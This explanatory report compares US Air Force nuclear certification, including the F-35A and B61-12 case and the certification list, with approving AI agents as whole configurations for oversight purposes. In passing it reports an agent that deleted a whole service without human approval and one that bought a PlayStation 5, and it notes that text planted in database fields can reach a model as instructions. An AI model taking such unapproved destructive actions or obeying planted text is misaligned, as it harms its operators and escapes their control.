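# Certifying an AI Agent's Whole Configuration, on the Model of Nuclear Certification

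## Nuclear certification and the parts of an AI agent

Nuclear certification is the US Air Force's formal finding that equipment, software, procedures, people and units are fit for work with nuclear weapons. It covers the aircraft that carries a bomb, the vehicle that lifts the bomb into place, the test set that checks the connections, the software in each, and the crews. An item that has worked well for years in conventional operations still needs certification before anyone may use it in nuclear ones.

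An AI agent is also an assembly, made up of a trained model and the software that lets it use tools over many steps, for example to query a database, draft a document or send a message. A model that can only produce text without tools can delete a server if it has an administrator's password. It therefore matters whether an approval covers everything the agent runs with or only the model, though it is natural to talk of approving "a model" because developers test and release models by name. The Air Force faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons and approves the whole arrangement.

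### Nuclear surety and its four standards

Nuclear surety is the military term for the policies, procedures and controls that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. In the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the service commits itself to as much surety as operations allow, from the development of a weapon system until the weapon's use or dismantlement. The program serves four standards, which the Department of Defense sets in a directive of its own. In plain words:

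1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately ready, launch or release a weapon without an emergency war order or a direction from competent authority.
3. No weapon may become ready, launch or fall by mistake, either in normal conditions or in abnormal ones that could credibly occur, such as a fire or a crash.
4. Weapons must be secure against theft, seizure and tampering.

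Each standard calls for "positive measures", which are deliberate safeguards such as a design feature, a physical barrier or a procedure. The Air Force counts the equivalent of only four pounds of TNT as a significant nuclear yield. Mistakes and deliberate misuse need different safeguards. A cover over a switch keeps a pilot from bumping it but won't stop one who means to press it. To prevent deliberate misuse, the Air Force relies partly on the two-person concept, under which nobody has access to a weapon alone.

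The standards specify outcomes but not how an engineer would show that a particular bomb rack or piece of software achieves them, so the Air Force supplies detailed design criteria. It treats full compliance with these criteria as enough to satisfy the Defense Department's directive. A program that departs from a criterion must produce a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chance of a bad event over the system's lifetime (from one in ten down to one in a trillion) with its severity (from a local scattering of plutonium up to a full detonation). The combined risk must be no worse than "high". This limit is stricter than it sounds, because the Air Force added three categories above "high" for nuclear work: "very high", "extreme" and "existential".

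The Air Force uses certification to show that it meets the standards. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended in March 2026) requires procedures, personnel, equipment, software, facilities and organizations to be certified before they are used in handling, maintaining or operating real nuclear weapons. One half of the process covers design, and the other covers the unit that will do the work. An official database, the Master Nuclear Certification List, records which items have passed.

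The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) warns developers against looking at software in isolation from hardware and calls a "systems view" essential. It counts scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does, so the manual covers an easily edited settings file as well as compiled code. Much of an AI agent's behavior comes from files of this kind.

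The stakes are much lower for a planning agent than for a nuclear weapon. An agent that orders the wrong pump wastes money and may ground an aircraft for a week. The comparison concerns what an approval should cover, and does not imply that an office agent needs as much scrutiny as a bomb.

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical AI agent plans maintenance for a squadron of transport aircraft. The example is realistic enough, since the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists optimized maintenance schedules among the gains the service expects from AI. The agent runs on an unclassified military network, reads a parts database, drafts orders and sends messages. Its full description follows.

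| Part | In the maintenance-planning agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 4.1 |
| Scaffold | Scaffold S, release 2.3: standing instructions, a control loop with a limit of 20 steps per request, memory, and the code that handles tool calls |
| Tools | Parts lookup, order drafter, message sender |
| Permissions | Read the parts database; create and edit draft orders, but not submit them; send messages to the squadron and the base supply office only |
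| Memory | Notes on open repair jobs, which the scaffold deletes after 30 days |
| Operating environment | An unclassified military network, a live parts database, and a human scheduler who starts each request and reviews each draft order |

Suppose a mechanic finds a leaking hydraulic pump, and the scheduler asks the agent to plan the replacement. The scaffold combines the request with its standing instructions, its saved notes and a description of each tool, and passes it all to the model as text. The model returns text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to look up the pump's part number. The model cannot reach the database, so the scaffold recognizes the request, runs the lookup under the agent's account, adds the result to the text (none in stock here, two at another base) and calls the model again. The new output contains a request to draft an order, and after that a message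 to the supply office. The loop stops when the model returns an answer without a tool request, or when it reaches 20 steps. The scheduler then reads the draft and decides whether to submit it.

The model is the trained network, defined exactly by its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. It determines which step the agent takes next, how the agent reads an ambiguous part number, and whether the agent checks stock before drafting an order. If the squadron moves from version 4.1 to version 4.2 of the model, all of these behaviors may change, even if the rest of the agent stays the same.

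The scaffold is the software around the model. It controls what the model can read, how many steps it may take, and when it needs a person's approval. Changing the scaffold can change the agent's behavior considerably, even if the weights stay the same. For example, deleting the instruction to look for substitute parts would change how the agent plans, and raising the step limit from 20 to 500 would let it run much longer before anyone looked at its work.

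A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, and a permission is what the agent's accounts and credentials allow it to read, change or send. The two are easy to confuse because both limit what the agent can do. The message-sending tool could reach any address on the network, but the agent's account lets it write to only two offices. If the account allowed more addresses, the same agent could write to every base in the country without any change to the model, scaffold or tool.

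An incident at Amazon Web Services shows how much depends on the parts of an agent other than its model. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts the incident, which the Financial Times first reported. An agent called Kiro was upgrading a software service when it reportedly deleted the entire service to start over, without having to ask a person. The outage lasted 13 hours. A better model might have chosen a better upgrade, but the bad choice led to an outage because the agent had the power to delete the service and no step in the process required human approval. A review of the model alone would have missed both the agent's power to delete and the lack of an approval step. Another agent, which ran a vending machine for the Wall Street Journal, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", which it probably could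 not have done without a way to pay.

The code for an agent's memory is part of the scaffold, but the memory's contents change with use, which complicates any approval. If the maintenance agent saves a note on Monday that one supplier's pumps arrive cracked, the note will affect the orders it drafts on Friday. An inspector who tested the agent before it saved the note would not have seen how the note changes those orders.

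An agent's operating environment consists of the network, data, other systems and people around it. The environment affects the agent's behavior because the agent reads from it. If the parts database has a free-text field for remarks, for example, anyone who can type in that field can put text in front of the model, including text written as an instruction. The Air Force is strict about the environment of its own software. It accepts programs that the National Security Agency has qualified for the agency's own equipment, without a second design certification, but only if the physical and development environments are identical to those of the original approval. The Department of the Air Force specifies that a development environment includes the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler.

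An agent's configuration consists of its model, scaffold (which includes memory), tools, permissions and operating environment. The argument for approving whole configurations is that each of these parts can change what the agent does, as in the pump example. The argument for approving models is mostly that it saves work. Thousands of agents may use the same model, and whatever testers learn about its general abilities and failings is useful for all of them. Examining each agent separately would repeat much of the same work. The amount of extra work would depend on how many agents there are and how quickly people make new ones.

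### AI agents in the US armed forces

The US military is creating a great many AI agents very quickly. In December 2025 the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. On March 10, 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which, according to Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026), lets users build agents in ordinary language without programming skills. A user might make an agent that drafts award nominations or breaks a project into a checklist. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds that agents can take in various data sources and that users can share them with their teams for immediate use.

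By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available, personnel had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. (A session is one use of one agent by one person.) Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, gave a figure of 100,000 agents that month, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Later counts are inconsistent. In May, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee that the platform had 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Six weeks later, a notice from the same office put the number of agents at "hundreds of thousands" and the number of users at over 1.6 million (CDAO 2026). Perhaps "built" and "deployed" are different counts, which would explain the drop from April to May. There may also have been no settled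 rule for what counts as one agent.

The user numbers are only slightly more reliable. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that a senior official said at a conference on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported another official's weekly figure, which is higher than the 1.7 million total. One of the numbers was probably out of date. On either count, more than half of the department's personnel have used the platform.

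Most of these agents do paperwork, and the popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates that a person is supposed to check. They are authorized for unclassified work at Impact Level 5, a Defense Department grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Other projects go beyond paperwork. The Pentagon announced a set of tools called Agent Network in June, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options for targets. The Pentagon said that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously. Stanley also told Congress about a tool closer to the invented maintenance agent, the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which applies AI to decisions about supply and risk for the forces in the Indo-Pacific.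 Officials also plan to put frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, on secret and top-secret networks.

The underlying models can change. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on August 31 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok to GenAI.mil, which now offers models from three suppliers. Anthropic's Claude was to have joined them, but after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. An order to remove a supplier's products can force an agent's owner to replace the model while keeping the rest of the agent. Cost may have the same effect more gradually. Stanley told the September conference that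 computing capacity was short and that the department needed models of the right size for each job.

Responsibility for the agents is harder to trace than it was. An executive order in September requires federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and Stanley's office is now the Super Intelligence Office. The new term changes no existing regulation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, its main command-and-control software. The Air Force's nuclear rules, by contrast, require a program manager for nuclear-certified items.

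Pentagon officials raise the serious objection that anything resembling nuclear certification would be slow. Andrew Mapes, then the AI office's acting deputy head, told a symposium in the spring that the military cannot take five to ten years to bring in something new, and argued that the danger lies in being overtaken by adversaries. Reviewing every agent individually would indeed be slow. At one working day each, the 103,000 agents that personnel built in those first weeks would occupy about 400 reviewers for a year. But many of them are probably near-copies with the same model, the same tools and no power to do more than draft a document, and a sensible scheme would not examine each of those from scratch.

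## How an aircraft and a nuclear weapon are certified together

Under the Department of the Air Force instruction on nuclear certification, the process begins with a filing that describes a new item or a change to an old one. The process ends there if the proposal could not affect certification. A new aircraft goes through years of tests and needs approval from several offices, because the Air Force approves it for use with a particular weapon and must show that the two work together.

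Design certification covers the equipment, its software, the rules for its use and the written procedures. It is the job of the program manager, the official responsible for developing and supporting a system. Operational certification covers the people who will use the equipment, and is the job of the major command that operates it. A command cannot hold a unit's first nuclear inspection until the design is certified.

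This certification system is the Air Force's own. According to the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024), a Defense Department manual leaves the safety certification of weapon systems to the military departments, so the Navy is responsible for certifying its own weapon systems.

### The impact statement and the plan

A program manager who is developing a new system or wants to change a certified one first sends a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which runs the certification program. The statement describes what the item does and gives the manager's estimate of what it could affect, from the electrical connection with the weapon to the training of crews. It must arrive at least 45 days before the Air Force asks companies for proposals. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force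 Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994) already included this deadline and advised commands to raise nuclear requirements early to disrupt programs as little as possible.

The 1994 instruction also exempted some equipment from design certification, including pliers, wrenches, screwdrivers, and the chains and straps that hold a load down during ground transport. A multimeter was exempt too, unless it connected directly to a nuclear weapon.

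The center sends each impact statement to the offices responsible for the separate parts of the process, including the Air Force Safety Center and the command that will use the item. If they find no effect on certification, the center sends the manager a letter closing the case, which sometimes also tells the manager to correct the official list. Program managers have schedules and budgets to protect, so it matters that other offices check their estimates.

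If the offices do find an effect, the center drafts a basic Certification Requirements Plan, which lists the tasks the program must complete. The program manager adds methods, responsibilities and dates. Every office involved then signs the plan, and the center approves it. The tasks vary by project. A new test set might need only a safety review and some new procedures, while a new aircraft needs nearly everything. If the project changes, the manager has to amend the plan and collect the signatures again.

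A plan turns the vague question of whether a system is fit for nuclear work into a list of tasks that all the offices have accepted in advance. Auditors can then check whether those tasks were completed. When the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General examined the certification of three aircraft for the B61-12 bomb, evaluators found that the Air Force had completed every design task in each aircraft's plan. However, a plan does not include tasks for hazards that nobody anticipated.

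### The four components of design certification

Once the plan is approved, the program enters the execution phase and carries out its tests and analyses. Design certification has four components, and a different authority grants each.

| Component | What it establishes | Who grants it | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The aircraft and the weapon fit and function together in the conditions they will meet | Surety and Certification Division, Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center | Nuclear Compatibility Certification Statement |
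| Nuclear safety design | Hardware and software meet the Air Force's safety criteria | Weapons Safety Division, Air Force Safety Center | Nuclear Safety Design Certification Letter |
| Weapon system safety rules | Operating restrictions keep the system within the four surety standards | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | Safety Rules Approval Letter, and the rules themselves |
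| Technical orders | Written procedures are complete, accurate and safe | The agency that manages the technical orders | Technical Order Approval Notification Letter |

For the safety design component, the program manager writes a Nuclear Surety Evaluation, which explains how the design meets each criterion, and sends it to the Safety Center. A design can pass without meeting every criterion, but the manager must list each departure, estimate the likelihood and severity of any harm it could cause, explain what the program has done about it, and have an authorized official formally accept the remaining risk. The Safety Center can also attach restrictions to its letter, and the U.S. Air Force explained in 1994 that a restriction may compensate for a deficiency in the design. The program manager must then make sure that the technical orders used by the people handling the weapon include the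 restriction.

The safety rules limit what people may do with the system once it is in service. The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group studies the weapon system and drafts the rules. Its chair comes from the Safety Center, and its members come from the Air Force, the combatant commands, the Department of Energy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency concerned with weapons of mass destruction. The Under Secretary, a civilian, decides whether to approve the draft, and no unit may use the system operationally with real weapons before that approval. A significant change in the mission or the concept of operations may require a new study, even if the aircraft itself is physically unchanged.

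Technical orders are the Air Force's official manuals. For a nuclear aircraft, they cover loading, unloading, maintenance, troubleshooting, testing and delivery of the weapon. Manuals are certified along with the machine because a technician who connects two cables in the wrong order can defeat a good design. The Department of the Air Force calls current technical orders critical to keeping a weapon system certified, and requires anyone who finds a mistake in one to report it.

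When the program has completed every design task in the plan, the center's commander signs a Design Certification Summary. The Air Force's official list then shows the item as certified in design, but no one may use it in nuclear operations yet.

### Where the combination is written down

The Department of Energy is responsible for designing and producing nuclear weapons, and the Air Force for the aircraft, so neither can establish alone that a given bomb will work on a given aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A*, a 2013 military standard for compatibility certification, traces the authority for this work to a 1953 memorandum of agreement between the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then made the country's nuclear weapons. The commission's weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy, and is now done by its National Nuclear Security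 Administration. The standard's successor, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Certification of Weapon Systems, Subsystems, and Associated Facilities and Equipment* (2017), instead cites the Air Force's certification instruction as its authority. The Energy Department still issues its own documents under that instruction.

The 2013 standard defines compatibility as the ability of two or more components to work in the same system or environment without interfering with each other. To establish it, engineers start on the ground by calculating and measuring the forces on the bomb and the aircraft. These engineers come from the aircraft's contractor and from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. They check whether the aircraft can carry the bomb safely and whether being carried could damage the bomb. In further tests under the U.S.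 Air Force standard, a test bomb is dropped from a stationary aircraft to measure how hard the rack pushes it away, how fast it leaves, and whether it clears the structure around it.

Crews then do a fit test for every arrangement in which the aircraft might carry the weapon. They load and unload a test unit at each position, using production hardware or its equivalent. An electrical test covers the Aircraft Monitor and Control system, which monitors the weapon and controls its safing, arming and fuzing. This test includes a flight because a connection that works in a hangar may fail in the air.

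Other flights measure the heat, vibration and noise that the weapon has to withstand. For an aircraft with an internal weapon bay, the U.S. Air Force standard also calls for measuring how much the bay doors shake, because a door that moves too far could come too close to the bomb during release. Finally, pilots release test bombs in flight. Thorough computer modeling and wind tunnel testing can reduce the number of drops, but some are always needed to check the predictions, at least at the extremes of speed and altitude.

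Two engineering drawings record the interface. The mechanical drawing gives dimensions, clearances and forces, and the electrical drawing shows the circuits that connect the aircraft's electronics to the weapon. According to the U.S. Air Force standard, the program manager updates the engineering documents if the test results meet the specifications. The Energy Department's side then issues or updates its approvals, and the Nuclear Weapons Center issues the Air Force's certificate last.

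The Energy Department's main document is the Major Assembly Release, which Sandia prepares and the National Nuclear Security Administration approves. It is a statement that weapon material is satisfactory for release to the military from a given date, for specified uses and with specified exceptions. For a bomb, it includes the Aircraft Compatibility Control Drawing, in which Sandia sets out how far a particular bomb and aircraft are compatible and what restrictions apply. Sandia maintains the drawing, so the Air Force cannot broaden the listed compatibility on its own authority.

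The Air Force's Nuclear Compatibility Certification Statement defines the certified configuration of the aircraft system. The Nuclear Weapons Center keeps one for each aircraft type, such as the F-16 or the B-52. The statement partly overlaps with the weapon side's Major Assembly Release, which contains data on both the aircraft and the bomb. If the aircraft or the bomb changes, someone outside the organization that changed it has to reconsider a document.

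Knowledge about an AI agent is often divided in a similar way. The company that trained the model knows how it made the weights but may never see the agent's tools, and the squadron that set the permissions knows little about the training. Neither would test the model together with its tools and permissions unless somebody assigned them to do it.

### Operational certification and the first unit

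A certified design still needs people who can use it properly. The using command trains the unit's crews and maintainers for the mission and, separately, in nuclear surety. It also enrolls them in the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which is meant to keep unreliable people away from nuclear duties. The unit must then earn a rating of "Ready" in an Initial Nuclear Surety Inspection. When all this is complete, the command sends the center an Operational Certification Letter.

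The requirement applies to new aircraft, but also when the Air Force gives a nuclear mission to a unit that did not have one, or when a nuclear unit receives a significant modification to its existing equipment.

The Air Force considers a weapon system nuclear-certified once its design is certified and one unit has passed operational certification. The center's commander then signs a Nuclear Certification Summary, and the official list is updated to show that the system may support nuclear operations. Units that receive the system later do not repeat the design work, but each must pass its own initial inspection before it counts as nuclear-capable.

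Including the first unit in the system's own certification lets inspectors watch ordinary crews use the new manuals and equipment. They may discover that a procedure its writers found satisfactory is hard to follow on a flight line. A similar arrangement could work for the Pentagon's AI agents that are near-copies of one another. A reviewer could examine the common design once, then check separately that each office had trained its users and set the permissions correctly.

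### Release and sustainment

The fielding phase normally begins when the center issues a summary letter covering either the design alone or the whole system. The program manager recommends release, and the using command authorizes it with any restrictions it thinks necessary. A new item reaches units through a technical order. For a modification to a certified item, the program manager issues a Time Compliance Technical Order, which tells units how to carry out a one-time change.

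Aircraft that carry nuclear weapons also fly conventional missions, which sometimes need a part before its nuclear certification is finished. The Air Force can then release the part for conventional use only, or for the training that operational certification requires. A squadron's aircraft may therefore have equipment installed that is not allowed for nuclear use.

After fielding, the system stays in the sustainment phase until the Air Force modifies, retires or decertifies it. The responsible offices read deficiency reports, inspect units and periodically review the safety rules. A change that alters the certification status sends the item back to the identification phase, which starts with a new impact statement. The March 2026 amendment mainly updated references and added the Nuclear Certification Analysis Tool, software for submitting and tracking cases.

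### The F-35A and the B61-12

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three variants. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can take off from short ones and land vertically, and the F-35C operates from aircraft carriers. The B61-12 is the newest in-service version of the B61, a nuclear bomb that entered the American inventory in 1968. Its development began in 2012, and it replaces four older versions. It is about 12 feet long and weighs 825 pounds.

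The F-35A carries the bomb inside the aircraft, which posed a problem that earlier fighters had not. Sandia National Laboratories' *Flight tests to show B61-12 will work on Air Force's newest fighter* describes the first drop from an F-35A, at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada on August 25, 2020. Flying faster than sound at about 10,500 feet, the aircraft released a B61-12 with mock nuclear components, which hit the target area about 42 seconds later. This was the first release of a B61-12 from an internal bay at supersonic speed, and the first test to exercise all the mechanical, electrical, communication and release systems between this bomb and this aircraft. Sandia and its partners had completed full demonstrations of the same bomb with the F-15E fighter in March and the B-2 bomber in July, but those tests could not show how it would leave an F-35A.

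About a year later, the Air Force conducted what it called the graduation flight test. Two F-35As took off from Nellis Air Force Base and dropped two mock bombs at different speeds and altitudes. According to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *F-35A Completes Key Milestone with release of B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies (JTAs)* (2021), these were the last of ten guided releases and completed the on-aircraft testing for the F-35A's initial certification. Heflin reported in *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone* that this was the first time an F-35A representative of those in service had dropped the most realistic version of the test bomb. The Defense and Energy Departments then began to analyze the data together.

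Their analysis and the remaining paperwork took almost another year. The commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center approved the F-35A's design certification on September 29, 2022, after the F-15E's on April 22 and the B-2's on July 8. The title of the F-15E's approval letter includes both the bomb and version 8.0.1N of the Operational Flight Program, the software that runs the aircraft's systems. The Air Force's approval was specific to an F-15E running that release with that bomb.

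Air Force rules require nuclear software to be verified by a team that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the prime contractor. During the F-35A's certification, officials in the F-35 Joint Program Office had trouble working out what this independence required of the team, the program office and the contractor. After some correspondence, the head of the Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division accepted the software verification and issued the safety design letter.

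The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Air Force had met its requirements, but that the guidance was unclear enough to put future certifications at risk. The process depended on independence, a term that nobody had defined. The report recommended that the software manual define all three kinds of independence and explain how a verification team may use the contractor's laboratory, equipment and software. The Air Force agreed and promised the changes by April 2025. A similar question about independence would arise for an AI agent if the model's developer also supplied the test environment.

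Full certification came on October 12, 2023, a little over a year after the design approval and three months before the date that the United States had promised its NATO allies. Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb* (2024) quotes a program spokesman, Russ Goemaere, who said that the effort had taken more than ten years and involved 16 government and industry bodies. The flight drops and everything after them took just over three of those years. The F-15E needed only about three and a half months to get from design approval to operational certification, probably because it was already a nuclear aircraft and its units had less to learn. (The Inspector General's report of May 2024 counts only the F-15E as fully certified, but the evaluation appears to have ended before October 2023.)

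The certification excludes the F-35B and F-35C, and it covers the B61-12 but no older B61 bombs. Among American F-35As, only those at designated units had both design and operational certification, according to Goemaere. In 2021 Heflin wrote that only units with a nuclear mission would receive the hardware and staff to configure and maintain nuclear-capable aircraft. Air Combat Command has since told Breaking Defense that it expects every Air Force F-35A, from any production lot, to be in a nuclear-certified configuration eventually. A squadron without a nuclear mission would still need its own operational certification. The F-35A does not need the Block 4 upgrades to use the B61-12.

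The choice of variant can have expensive consequences. Britain already flies the F-35B, but El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026) reports that Britain will buy at least 12 F-35As to bring the Royal Air Force back into NATO's nuclear mission. The variants share a name and many parts, but the F-35A's certificate does not cover the F-35B, however well the F-35B performs in service.

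Allied units also have to qualify. The Air Force may not let another country use American nuclear weapons until it has confirmation that the country's systems, equipment and procedures meet the same certification criteria as American ones. In November 2023, a month after the American certification, a US team inspected the Dutch F-35 force and found it "Ready for Operations". The War Zone's *Dutch F-35s Gain Nuclear Strike Mission "Initial Certification"* quotes the Dutch air combat commander, Johan van Deventer, announcing that the inspection gave the force its initial certification for the deterrence mission.

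Testing has continued since then. An F-35 carried and dropped inert B61-12s at Tonopah from August 19 to 21, 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Dropped Inert Nukes in Flight Tests* describes these as stockpile tests, which check that weapons already in the inventory remain safe and effective, unlike the earlier certification tests. Telemetry equipment replaces the nuclear components, and military personnel practice the handling procedures they would use with a real weapon. Sandia Lab News' *B61-12 flight tests yield positive results* reports that engineers also brought a test bomb to a chosen temperature before an F-35 carried and released it, a first for this aircraft.

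## What the Master Nuclear Certification List records

Under the Department of the Air Force instruction on nuclear certification, the Master Nuclear Certification List is the sole authority on an item's certification status. The Nuclear Weapons Center maintains it as an online database. A crew about to lift a nuclear bomb with a loading truck can check the list to see whether the truck is certified, without tracing the letters and test reports behind the certification.

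### What the list covers

The list covers weapon systems and their components, support equipment, software and facilities. Support equipment includes vehicles, test sets, lifting gear and the software that runs on them. Bomb racks and pylons are nuclear-certified too, but the Air Force treats them as parts of the aircraft and manages them under different rules. Facilities are the buildings in the continental United States where people store, handle or maintain nuclear weapons, together with their cranes, power supply and lightning protection. A missile silo counts as part of the missile system.

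The list leaves out procedures, which the Air Force certifies through its technical orders. Technicians look in those manuals for the current version of a procedure. A loading truck's entry can therefore be correct even if the instructions for using the truck contain a mistake.

Some items are certified without having their own entry in the list. In its 2024 rules for Air Combat Command, the Department of the Air Force notes that the general part of the list contains a "Blanket Certification" for items that meet stated specifications. Units must survey these items like any other certified equipment. A missing part number therefore doesn't always mean that an item lacks certification. This slightly complicates the idea of the list as the sole authority, although its general text still covers these items.

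### Status and restrictions

The "Cert Status" column marks each item as "Design" or "Nuclear". "Design" means that the item has completed design certification but not operational certification, so nobody may use it to support nuclear operations. "Nuclear" means that the item has met every requirement in its certification plan and is available for nuclear operations. Under these rules, the F-35A would have shown "Design" for the year or so between its design approval and its full certification, so its presence on the list during that time would not have meant that it was available for nuclear operations.

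Even "Nuclear" is no evidence that a particular squadron is qualified, since a weapon system needs only one certified unit to earn the word.

An entry may also include restrictions, which limit the use of an item without canceling its certification. A hypothetical loading truck might be approved only for bombs under a certain weight. Some restrictions apply to every unit of a type. If the Safety Center attaches a restriction to its design letter, it also adds that restriction to the item's entry.

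Other restrictions apply to a single serial number. Suppose a forklift dents truck number 0417. The Air Force can bar that truck from nuclear work and leave identical trucks in service. It can do this at any time and for any reason, including damage, a modification or a change in how the unit plans to use the truck. Truck 0417 keeps its certification, and its unit must still account for it. If the truck is otherwise sound, it may still lift conventional bombs, because restrictions in the list apply only to nuclear operations.

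Under the U.S. Air Force's (2024) rules for units in Europe and Africa, a restriction is faster to impose than to lift. The command's equipment manager can restrict an item that has a defect bearing on nuclear surety, and must tell the item's users and engineers by the quickest means available. Officials consider only afterwards whether the restriction should be permanent or whether the item should lose its certification. Lifting a restriction requires a request that explains what caused the restriction, what the unit did about it, and how the repair meets the safety design criteria. The command's certification manager then files an impact statement and follows the request until the case closes.

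### Updates and access

The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list on the last working day of each month, and at other times if operations require it. Users can report a mistake by email or through a link in the database. The center can remove an obsolete item only if the commands that use it agree. It archives everything it removes, so an investigator can still look up equipment that is no longer on the list.

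The public cannot access the list. Users need a computer on a .mil or .gov network and a Common Access Card, the smart card that identifies military personnel and many contractors. Contractors who lack either one must ask the center for information.

NATO countries that host American nuclear weapons cannot open the database either. They receive an extract as an Excel spreadsheet, which they use to check the support equipment, hardware and software that they own. An extract can become outdated, as can the printouts that American units in Europe use. The U.S. Air Force considers a printout valid if it is newer than the "Last Update" date on the database's main page. Otherwise, the user must attach the official summary of changes for the whole period since printing, to show that no change affects the items on the page.

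### Which document defines the permitted pairings

The Master Nuclear Certification List records only the status of items and their restrictions. The permitted pairings of aircraft and nuclear bombs are in the compatibility statement and Sandia's drawing, so someone planning a nuclear operation would have to consult several sources.

| What a user needs to know | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Whether a type of loading truck is certified | The list, under certification status |
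| Whether truck number 0417 may lift a nuclear bomb today | The list, under restrictions |
| Which nuclear bombs an aircraft type may carry | The compatibility statement and Sandia's drawing |
| How to load the bomb | Technical orders |
| What equipment a certified storage building contains | The Facility Certification Configuration Document |
| Whether a particular squadron is ready for the work | The results of its own nuclear surety inspections |

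The list's entries can be short because other documents define the combinations. This suits a technician looking up a truck by its part number, who needs a short answer. A full account of how the truck, the aircraft and the bomb fit together would get in the way.

Copying the list for AI agents without those other documents would leave out the most valuable part of the system. A register with one row for each approved component might show that a model, a database lookup and a message sender have all passed review. An office could then connect all three and give the agent an account that can write to any address on the network. Every row would be correct, but nobody would have examined the combination. A list of certified agents would need to contain the whole configuration or refer to a document that does.

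### Checking equipment against the list

Program managers must supply enough identifying information for people to positively match an entry on the list to the object in front of them. Under the Department of the Air Force's rules for the Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex, a repair depot in Georgia, inspectors match hardware by its part number, model number and National Item Identification Number (a supply code), and software by its part number and Computer Program Identification Number. For the F-35A, they instead use its "software data loadout".

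If any character on an item's identification plate differs from the list, the depot must treat the item as uncertified until someone resolves the discrepancy. This is sensible, since a single different digit may indicate a later version that nobody has reviewed. A missing element, however, is acceptable if the others are correct.

The depot forbids marking an item to show that it is certified. The rules give no reason, but a sticker would probably still mark a truck as certified after the Air Force had restricted it. Without stickers, people have to check the list.

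Every year, units must survey all their certified support equipment, confirm that its identification is readable, and compare it with the list. This applies even to units without a nuclear mission, presumably because equipment moves between bases. At Warner Robins, monitors also keep recent photographs of the identifying marks, and the depot conducts random audits. The survey does not cover equipment deployed with expeditionary forces, equipment in depot maintenance, leased government vehicles, or the chains and straps that hold a weapon down in transit. When equipment returns from a deployment or a depot, the receiving unit is supposed to inspect it for unauthorized modifications before using it in nuclear operations.

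That inspection matters because a plate identifies only the type of an item. If a mechanic swaps an unapproved circuit board into a test set, the plate stays the same and the test set passes the survey. The software numbers are labels too, so matching them does not prove the code is unaltered.

The list also changes between surveys. Commands must have their nuclear units review the changes at least once a month. The U.S. Air Force's (2021) rules for Air Mobility Command, which runs the transport fleet, also require nuclear units to check the equipment itself against the list on receipt and every month afterwards. For other units, the check is yearly. A monthly review could still miss a restriction that the center adds the next day. Units in Europe avoid this problem by checking the date of the list's last update before any work with nuclear weapons. If they cannot match an item to the list,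 they mark it "Not Certified for Nuclear Operations" in its maintenance records and do not use it for such work until they resolve the discrepancy.

Consulting a separate database takes time, and people under pressure may skip it. DPAS's *SCR*, a change request for the Defense Property Accountability System, proposed adding an indicator to maintenance work orders for nuclear-certified assets. Technicians must follow additional maintenance rules for these assets, and the indicator would save them from looking up an asset's status each time they opened a work order.

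Defects that appear in use go into a nuclear deficiency report, which the Air Force calls a DULL SWORD. Units without a nuclear mission file these reports too, and Warner Robins allows five days for filing. Safety staff look for trends in the reports, since repeated failures, such as six failed hoists, may indicate a design fault rather than what may be bad luck in a single case. The U.S. Air Force (2023) rules for Maxwell Air Force Base exclude from these reports ordinary wear and known faults for which the manuals already give a specific diagnosis and repair.

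### Known failures

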